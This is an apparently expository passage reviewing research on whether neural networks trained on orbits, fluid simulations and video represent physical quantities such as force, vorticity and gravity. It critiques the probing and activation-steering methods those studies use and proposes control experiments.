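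The Keplerian model made better long-range predictions, which Liu and colleagues attribute to its greater robustness to noise. Accuracy therefore did not favor a force-based model, and they had to remove most of the transformer's memory to get one.

### Two descriptions of the same orbit

Both sets of variables can predict the orbit because one can convert between them. Suppose a planet is at (1, 0) with velocity (0, 1.2). With GM = 1, half the length of its ellipse is

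a = 1 / (2/r − v²) = 1 / (2 − 1.44) = 1.79

The ellipse's eccentricity, which measures how elongated it is, is 0.44, so b is 1.60. The planet is at its closest approach, and the vector is (0.44, 0). Someone who knows the ellipse, the planet's place on it and its direction of travel can calculate the position and velocity. The force here is (−1, 0), but predicting where the planet goes also requires the velocity.

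Two successive positions determine the velocity, so they contain the same information. The short-context transformer could therefore compute the ellipse, and an R² of 0.9 means that much of this information is still easy to read from its hidden states. The labels "Newtonian" and "Keplerian" describe which quantities can be read most accurately with a linear probe, but they don't establish how either network calculates the next position.

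A sudden push to the planet would test the difference in behaviour. Two positions recorded after the push are enough to determine the new orbit, but a network that fits one ellipse to the last 100 positions would mostly be fitting the old orbit, so its predictions should be wrong. Liu and colleagues speculate that a force-based model would cope better with unfamiliar situations, but they do not report such a test.

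### Could an untrained network reveal the force?

Controls for probes include the raw input and an untrained network, and Liu and colleagues report neither for force. These controls matter here because GM is always 1. The force is then

force = −position / r³

so it depends only on the current position, which the transformer receives as input. If every orbit were a circle of radius 1, the force would simply be the position with its sign reversed, and a linear probe on the raw input would score 1. With ellipses of many sizes it would score lower. It would score about 0 for the size of the force, which is the same on opposite sides of the star.

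A linear probe would probably do better on an untrained network than on the raw input, because the network passes the positions through many random nonlinear functions, which the probe can combine to approximate 1/r². It is hard to say without trying whether it could reach 0.999. Some simulated planets come within 0.1 of the star, where the force is 100 times as strong as at a distance of 1, and such sharp peaks are hard to fit.

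Comparing the two context lengths only partly replaces this control. Even before training, attention over 100 positions mixes the current position with many others, which may make the force harder to read. Testing this would require probing untrained networks with both context lengths.

There is also a simpler reason why the short-context score should be high. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current − previous + Δt² × force

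On a circular orbit of radius 1, with Δt = 0.2, a planet that moves from x = 0.98 to x = 1 will next be at approximately 2 − 0.98 − 0.04 = 0.98, where the 0.04 comes from the star's pull. If a hidden state holds both input positions and an accurate prediction, a linear probe can recover the force by rearranging this equation, however the network arrived at its prediction. The approximation fails near the star, where a planet moves far in one step.

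The equation also gives a way to test by intervention whether the transformer uses force. If it does, adding 1 to the force along its direction in the hidden state, without changing the two positions, should move the prediction by 0.04. Liu and colleagues report only probes, which show that force can be read from the hidden state but don't establish that the transformer uses it.

A context of two positions would also be too short for Vafa and colleagues' data, where the star's mass varies. If GM were 2 instead of 1, the next position in the example would be 0.94 instead of 0.98, but the first two positions are consistent with either value. A third position would be enough to determine which one applies. Liu and colleagues explain how a transformer can come to represent force in a simpler problem, but they have not solved the original problem.

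### Better forecasts without better forces

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, went back to binned coordinates and trained a transformer of almost the same size as Vafa and colleagues' on 100,000 single-planet systems. They tried several ways of adding physical structure. One made the network also predict angular momentum during training, and another made it predict each planet's movement relative to its star. A third, "pairwise geometry", added a module that works with the distances and relative motion between bodies. The "temporal objective" trained the network to predict how its own hidden state changes when a planet moves.

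They then fine-tuned each network on 25 force labels per orbit and measured the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces. A cosine of 1 means the two forces point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. The forecast results are averaged over three training runs, while the force results come from one run and are averaged over 16 combinations of planet and time step.

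| Network | Squared error of forecasts | Cosine of force direction |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.08 | 0.34 |
| Angular momentum | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Relative coordinates | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Relative coordinates, temporal objective | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| Pairwise geometry | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Pairwise geometry, temporal objective | 0.14 | 0.29 |

The network with the best forecasts had the worst force directions. Its cosine of 0.34 corresponds to an angle of about 70° from the correct direction, even though that direction runs from the planet to the star and the input contains both positions. A constant guess might score just as well. In a related test on one elongated orbit, a network scored 0.37, and replacing all its predictions with their average direction raised the score to 0.39.

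Angular momentum also improves forecasts less than it appears from the table. It helped in all five runs, but a few bad runs inflated the plain network's average error. The median error fell only from 0.18 to 0.13. In a five-run comparison of force directions, angular momentum made no difference (0.29 with and without it).

These results support Vafa and colleagues' finding that a network can forecast orbits accurately without producing accurate forces. They also show that a low score on the fine-tuning test can't show that a network never represented force. Christou and colleagues trained one network to output forces alongside its forecasts from the start, but it scored only 0.28 after they gave it a new output layer and fine-tuned it like the others. The test used stars about a hundred times heavier than any in the original training, which may partly explain the low score.

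### When the orbits cannot decide

Researchers can convert between ellipses and forces because both descriptions follow from the same law, but the data don't always determine that law. In *The Dynamics of Discoverability*, Gallo, Anselmi and Lazzari (2026) give the example of a circular orbit, which could result from gravity or from a spring that pulls the planet towards the centre. In suitable units, the force at distance r from the centre is 1/r² for gravity and r for the spring. The two forces are equal at r = 1, so every observation of a circular orbit with that radius fits both laws.

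Gallo and colleagues measure how well a dataset separates two laws f and g by their average squared difference over the states that the system visits:

D(f, g) = average of ‖f(x) − g(x)‖²

For the circle of radius 1, D is 0, so more data from the same orbit cannot distinguish gravity from a spring force. If half the observations came from a second circle of radius 1.1, the gravitational force there would be 0.83 and the spring force 1.10, and D would be about 0.04. The number of observations needed to tell the laws apart is proportional to the noise and inversely proportional to D. Elongated orbits make the laws easier to tell apart, because the star is at one focus of the ellipse under gravity and at the centre under a spring force.

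A wrong law can also pass an ordinary test on new data. Gallo and colleagues removed every correct term from the list of candidates used by SINDy, an equation-finding method, and applied it to a simple model of the atmosphere. In a regime where the model repeats a small cycle, the resulting equations still predicted held-out data with an R² of 1.00 on two of five trajectories. *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025) compares the orbit transformer with Ptolemy's epicycles, which accurately predicted planetary motion from a false theory.

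Lemos and colleagues had better data for finding a law, since their 31 bodies interact at distances ranging from those between planets and their moons to the width of the solar system. But Vafa and colleagues' simulated orbits also varied widely in size and shape, and the method that was given the true state recovered Newton's law from their labels. A lack of variety in the orbits therefore can't explain the transformer's failure. More varied orbits can rule out a spring-like force law, but they can't favour a description based on force over one based on the parameters of an ellipse if both predict every orbit equally well.

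## Fluid simulators and video generators: decoding and steering physical quantities

The evidence about force in the orbit networks came from probes and fine-tuning, which don't show whether a network uses force to make its predictions. Researchers have also tried steering two kinds of larger model, one trained on simulated fluids and the other on ordinary video.

Walrus is a transformer trained on The Well, a 15-terabyte collection of 16 kinds of simulation, including fluids, exploding stars and chemical reactions. It takes a system's recent states and predicts the change over the next time step. In *Physics Steering*, Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025) looked for directions in Walrus's hidden states that correspond to physical phenomena.

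### Subtracting smooth flow from swirling flow

Fear and colleagues started with shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid slide past each other. The flow can stay smooth (laminar) or roll up into vortices. They ran Walrus on 18 simulation settings with vortices and 10 without, and recorded the hidden states after the last processing block, just before the decoder turns them into pressure, velocity and other fields. They standardised these hidden states, averaged each group and subtracted:

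Δ = average with vortices − average without vortices

To steer Walrus, they added this direction to the hidden state a at every time step, with a number α to set the strength:

a′ = a + α ‖a‖² Δ / ‖Δ‖²

They then rescaled a′ to the length of a. For example, if a = (3, 4), Δ = (0, 5) and α = 0.4, a′ is first (3, 6), and rescaling it to length 5 gives (2.24, 4.47).

Subtracting the direction from a flow with two vortices made the vortices fade as α rose from 0.3 to 1, until the flow looked smooth. This could have a trivial explanation, because Walrus predicts changes, and setting those changes to zero would also keep an initially smooth flow smooth. Adding the direction to a laminar flow is therefore a better test. At strengths of about 0.1 to 0.4 the flow began to rotate in places, and at 0.4 to 0.5 it formed clear vortices.

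Fear and colleagues found two more directions in the same way. One came from simulations with high and low molecular diffusion. Adding this direction blurred the boundary between the fluids, and subtracting it sharpened the boundary. The other came from two versions of one simulation sampled at different frame rates, and made a vortex form earlier or later.

They also applied the shear-flow directions to other systems. Most of these tests used a single vector, the average of Δ over all places and times, because the systems differ in shape.

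| System | Direction | Effect of adding it |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid heated from below | Vortex | Convection starts earlier and grows larger, with large shifts in pressure |
| Colliding gases | Vortex | More and larger swirls, especially at shock fronts |
| Colliding gases | Speed | Shock fronts move faster, and new swirls appear along one of them |
| Reacting chemicals | Vortex | Small moving spots turn into spirals |

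The last result is the most surprising, because the chemical simulation contains no flowing fluid. Fear and colleagues suggest that Walrus may have learned an abstract representation of rotation. But under other settings this chemical system forms spirals without steering, so adding the direction may have switched Walrus from one learned pattern to another. Fear and colleagues don't report a comparison with a random direction of the same strength, which would show how easily the pattern changes.

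### Does the steered flow obey physics?

Fear and colleagues judged all these effects by looking at images. They chose α numerically but measured nothing in the steered flow, although Walrus outputs the velocities needed to do so. Vorticity, for example, has an exact definition:

vorticity = ∂v_y/∂x − ∂v_x/∂y

where v_x and v_y are the horizontal and vertical velocities. A fluid that turns like a solid disc, with velocity (−y, x), has a vorticity of 2 everywhere. A smooth shear flow with velocity (y, 0) has a vorticity of −1 although nothing in it swirls. Both groups of simulations therefore contain vorticity, and "vortex direction" is a more accurate name for Δ than "vorticity direction", which Fear and colleagues also use.

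They ask how Walrus produces a vortex in a flow that would not normally have one. It might add a realistic disturbance and then simulate its growth correctly, follow altered but consistent physics, or only make the output look more like a vortex. They leave the question open but note, in favour of real physics, that the pressure and velocity fields change together and that swirls appear where expected, such as along shock fronts.

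Fear and colleagues' appendix gives a reason to suspect the third possibility. The full version of Δ has a separate vector for each location, so it contains something like a picture of the average vortex, and they add it just before the decoder. Subtracting a vortex should flatten the pressure field, but when they subtracted the full Δ from a laminar flow, the field became a mirror image of the one they got by adding it, as if they had pasted in a negative of the picture.

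The averaged direction contains no spatial pattern. With it, the pressure field no longer inverted, and adding the direction still produced a vortex, though a smaller and less well-formed one. This is better evidence that Walrus itself determines where the vortex should go.

When the starting flow was close to the vortex regime, a small push was enough and the velocity and pressure fields looked reasonable. Flows further away needed such a strong push that these fields became completely distorted. This fits the idea of a disturbance that grows naturally, but a flow already close to forming vortices may respond to almost any disturbance, which is another reason to try random directions.

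Two tests would help to settle the question. The first is to put the steered fields into the equations of fluid motion and compare the error with that of an unsteered prediction. In an incompressible fluid, for instance, ∂v_x/∂x + ∂v_y/∂y must be zero everywhere. The second is to stop steering once the vortex has formed and pass the state to a conventional simulator. A physically possible vortex would evolve much as Walrus predicts, while one that only looks right would probably break up at once.

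### Speed, momentum and gravity in video generators

Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, replaced visual judgement with measurement in a study of three open video generators, Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0, with 5 to 14 billion parameters. All three are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a video remains. A transformer does the denoising on a compressed version of the video.

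Kneifl and colleagues simulated 200 short videos for each of three scenarios: a rolling ball, two colliding balls, and a ball thrown under gravity that varied between videos. They compressed each video, added a chosen amount of noise, ran the generator for one step and recorded its hidden states. They fitted linear probes to these states and tested them on held-out videos. With shuffled labels, the average R² was −0.056, so the probes did not succeed by memorising.

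As a baseline, they fitted the same kind of probe to the generator's input (the noisy compressed video and the clean first frame). The table shows R² for the hidden states around the object when signal and noise are equally strong, with the difference from the input probe in brackets.

| Quantity | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the rolling ball | 0.98 (+0.14) | 0.98 (+0.13) | 0.91 (+0.13) |
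| Its direction, x component | 0.99 (+0.07) | 0.99 (+0.25) | 0.87 (−0.01) |
| Total momentum of two balls | 0.74 (+0.24) | 0.76 (+0.54) | 0.58 (−0.01) |
| Gravity | 0.92 (+0.65) | 0.90 (+0.69) | 0.61 (+0.31) |
| Launch angle | 0.95 (+0.69) | 0.92 (+0.58) | 0.83 (+0.65) |
| Radius of the rolling ball | 0.99 (+0.68) | 0.97 (+0.56) | 0.95 (+0.37) |

With less noise, the input probe predicts the rolling ball's speed and direction about as well as the hidden-state probe does. For gravity and launch angle, the hidden-state probe still scored 0.40 to 0.69 higher in all three generators, even at the lowest noise level tested.

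The information is concentrated around the object. Probing a disc around it that covered 1% to 2% of the positions worked better than probing an average over all positions. For gravity in Wan 2.1, the R² was 0.92 with the disc and 0.13 with the average. A disc of the same size elsewhere in the picture did much worse, especially if it stayed still. A disc that mirrored the ball's motion kept some information about direction, so part of a probe's success may come from following the ball's path.

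That can't explain the results for single frames. Gravity affects how a ball's speed changes, so no single picture shows it. At one compressed frame, which combines several video frames, a probe on the clean compressed video reached an R² of 0.07 to 0.12 for gravity, while a probe on the hidden states reached 0.41 to 0.81. The transformer must therefore have moved information from other frames to that position.

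Kneifl and colleagues also tried the probes on new scenes, with a different floor, a can instead of a ball, another camera angle or five balls instead of two. Applied unchanged, the probes had a median R² of only 0.16, but their outputs still rose and fell with the true values. After the researchers used ten videos from the new scene to correct the scale and offset, the median R² was 0.88 for Wan 2.1, 0.91 for CogVideoX-1.5 and 0.30 for Open-Sora 2.0. This suggests that in the first two generators, the direction for a quantity carried over to new scenes and mainly the scale and offset needed correcting.

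### What a weak input baseline leaves open

Kneifl and colleagues conclude that the transformer constructs physical information that its input does not contain. Ghorbani (2026), in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, points out that this can't be literally true. The hidden states are a function of the compressed video, the prompt and random noise, and no computation can add information about a video's gravity that those inputs lack. A probe that does better on the hidden states shows only that the information is easier to read from them.

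For example, suppose a video shows a ball at heights of 0.8, 1.1 and 1.2 metres at 0, 1 and 2 seconds. Its downward acceleration is 2 × 1.1 − 0.8 − 1.2 = 0.2 m/s². Gravity can therefore be calculated from the video, but a linear probe on averaged image data can't locate the ball in each frame and then do this calculation.

The baseline can be misleading, as the results for the ball's radius show. The ball's size is visible in the first frame, yet the input probe for Wan 2.1 scored only 0.31 when it averaged over a disc around the object, compared with 0.94 when it averaged over the whole picture. This is probably because Kneifl and colleagues scaled the disc to the size of the ball, so the average inside it is much the same for large and small balls. The difference of 0.68 in the table therefore reflects how they averaged the input, not something the transformer computed.

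Ghorbani found a similar case in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, by Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026). They used IntPhys, a set of matched videos in which an object either behaves normally or does something impossible, such as vanishing. Linear probes on the hidden states of video generators could often tell the two apart, but probes on the compressed video were at chance, so they concluded that the generator constructs the signal. Ghorbani took the compressed video from Wan 2.1, measured the size of the change between successive frames in each cell of a four-by-four grid, and fitted a linear probe to these measurements. The probe picked out the possible video in 78% of pairs. The compressed video therefore already contained the signal, but the earlier probes missed it because a linear probe cannot take the absolute value of a change.

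Even given both results, the transformer does real computation when it turns positions in many frames into a number that a linear probe can read. A physicist who calculates gravity from a film does the same. But the claim is then about the form of the information, and the size of the gap depends on which probe one uses on the input.

Ghorbani also tested whether a generator's hidden states contain physical information missing from its output. The models generate human movement, and at each denoising step they produce an estimate of the finished motion. Adding a layer's hidden states to this estimate improved predictions of balance and flight by at most 0.01 when the readouts were equally flexible and equally tuned. The hidden states helped more only in predicting how fast a jumping body falls. In one model, they raised R² from 0.35 to 0.43 a fifth of the way through denoising, but this advantage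 faded in later steps.

### Making a ball roll the other way

For one quantity, whether a ball rolls left or right, Kneifl and colleagues tested whether the model uses the information as well as whether it encodes it. They fitted a probe with a separate vector for every position in the video. During the first quarter of the denoising steps, they rotated the hidden states at one layer partway towards "right". They used 52 random starting points from which the ball rolled left without steering, and a program tracked the ball in each new video.

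| Intervention | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push towards "right": ball now rolls right | 45% | 35% | 31% |
| Prompt asks for "right", no push | 30% | 1.7% | 4% |
| Push towards "left": ball now rolls right | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Push towards "left": ball still clearly rolls left | 77% | 50% | 33% |

In all three generators, the push reversed the ball more often than the prompt did, and the negative control, a push towards "left", never reversed it. This is good evidence that the direction affects the motion. But steering also damages the videos, as the last row shows. A push towards "left" should have changed these videos very little, yet in Open-Sora 2.0 the tracking program could no longer identify a leftward roll in two thirds of them. Adding a random push of the same strength as a further control would have shown how often damage alone sends the ball to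 the right.

The result also doesn't show that the generators have a variable for velocity. A ball that rolls right is on the right side of the picture in later frames. Since the probe has a separate vector for each position, it may encode where and when the ball should appear, much as the full Δ for Walrus contains a picture of a vortex.

Steering failed for the other quantities. The probes that accurately read speed, momentum and gravity use averaged hidden states, so they provide one vector for the whole video. Adding this vector at every position had no useful effect at low strength, and increasing the strength ruined the video before it changed the motion. Probes with a vector for every position would need far more than 200 videos to learn these quantities. Kneifl and colleagues suggest steering only the positions around the object, but this requires knowing where the object will be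 in a video that hasn't been generated yet.

The evidence that generators use a physical quantity is therefore strongest where probing their activations improves little on probing the input. Rolling direction can be steered, but a probe on the input also decodes it well. Gravity shows one of the largest improvements over the input probe, but no intervention has shown that any generator uses it.

### Steering that a probe scores

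VideoMAE is an encoder trained to reconstruct hidden parts of videos. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) reports steering whether it classifies an event as physically possible. Alam averaged VideoMAE's hidden states over all positions and trained a probe on each of its 12 layers to separate the possible from the impossible videos in IntPhys. The best probe, at layer 5, was 70% accurate. Alam then found that adding that same probe's direction to the hidden states raised the estimated probability of "impossible" to 1, while subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.

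The same probe supplied the direction and scored the result, so the outcome was guaranteed. The probe computes a score w · f + b from the averaged hidden state f, and the steering direction is v = w/‖w‖. After one adds αv to every position, the score is

w · (f + αv) + b = (w · f + b) + α‖w‖

A large enough α therefore gives any verdict one likes. This holds for every w, including one fitted to shuffled labels.

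Alam's test of where steering works has the same flaw. Adding the direction at any of layers 0 to 5 changed the probe's prediction for 25% of the 72 test videos, while adding it at layers 6 to 11 changed none. Alam takes this as evidence that the representation of physics is localised at layer 5 and before. But the probe takes layer 5's activations as input, and changes to later layers can't affect those, so steering at layers 6 to 11 would have no effect on the probe whatever VideoMAE represents.

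The probe scores also don't provide evidence of a special zone. The first layer scored 69.8% and layer 5 scored 70.1%, a difference well within the variation between test splits. Showing that steering changes more than the probe's output would require measuring a separate outcome, such as a prediction from the last layer or a reconstructed video. Alam names decoding into video as the next step.

Alam's zone comes from *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* by Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), who found that the accuracy of such probes rises sharply about a third of the way through the layers of several large video encoders. Smaller VideoMAE-v2 encoders showed no reliable rise, which may explain why Alam's small model shows no such rise either.

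Joseph and colleagues also tried to steer a ball's direction of motion. They chose a target angle, changed the hidden states and read the angle back with a probe. Changing the hidden states along one direction left an average error of more than 80°, close to the 90° expected from guessing. Changing them along all the directions their probes had found reduced the error to below 0.5°. They contrast this with Walrus, where one direction was enough, and suggest that the difference comes from the kind of training data. But the criteria for success were also very different, since Joseph and colleagues required a particular angle, while any visible increase in swirling counted as a success for Walrus.

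### Readable layers and influential layers

Esmati and colleagues used three video generators with about 1 to 2 billion parameters to test whether the layer where a probe works best is the layer that matters most, as researchers often assume. Probes were best at separating possible from impossible videos in the middle layers or somewhat later: layer 22 of 30 in a small version of Wan, 21 of 30 in CogVideoX and 17 of 28 in LTX.

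They then added noise to one layer at a time throughout video generation and measured how much less plausible the result became. In Wan, the early layers had the largest effect, peaking around layers 3 to 5. The first few layers had the largest effect in CogVideoX, as did both the early and late layers in LTX. These were not the layers with the most readable signal.

For example, suppose a network receives the positions 3 and 5 and predicts the next position as 2 × 5 − 3 = 7. A middle layer also computes the squared speed, (5 − 3)² = 4, which no later layer uses. Because the squared speed isn't a linear function of the positions, a linear probe can decode it only from the middle layer. Changing the 4 to a 9 there doesn't affect the prediction, but changing the position 5 to 6 in an early layer changes the prediction from 7 to 9.

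The experiment is weaker evidence than the example. Noise in an early layer passes through all the later ones, so it may damage the whole video, not just its physics. Esmati and colleagues also scored plausibility with a probe trained on undamaged videos, so a video may score as implausible only because its picture is damaged. They acknowledge that the score may inherit the probe's biases. The experiment shows which layers a generator depends on, but not which layers use information about plausibility. Testing that would require changing only the plausibility direction in each layer and measuring the video with something other than the probe.

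Joseph and colleagues came closer to this by interfering with a specific computation. They suppressed attention between nearby positions in space and time in the layers where direction of motion first becomes readable. The R² for direction fell from 0.97 to 0.14, and accuracy on possible and impossible events fell from 78% to 62%, while image classification hardly changed (33.7% to 33.1%). Short-range attention in these layers is therefore needed to make the information readable. Because probes again measured the effect, the experiment doesn't show whether the encoder relies on that information for its own task.

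Claims based only on probes therefore have to be narrower than they usually are. The layer where a probe scores highest is a good place to monitor a quantity, but it may not be where the model computes the quantity or where changing it would alter the output. Models with similar probe scores can also differ in other ways. Open-Sora 2.0 reached an R² of 0.91 for speed, not far behind the other two generators, but its probes transferred poorly to new scenes and it responded least to steering.

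If a generator uses a direction for gravity around the ball, raising the value there from 0.20 to 0.25 m/s² should increase the generated ball's downward acceleration by the same amount. This test is missing, but one could run it by tracking the ball, fitting a parabola to its height, as Ghorbani did for jumping bodies, and comparing the acceleration with 0.25 m/s².
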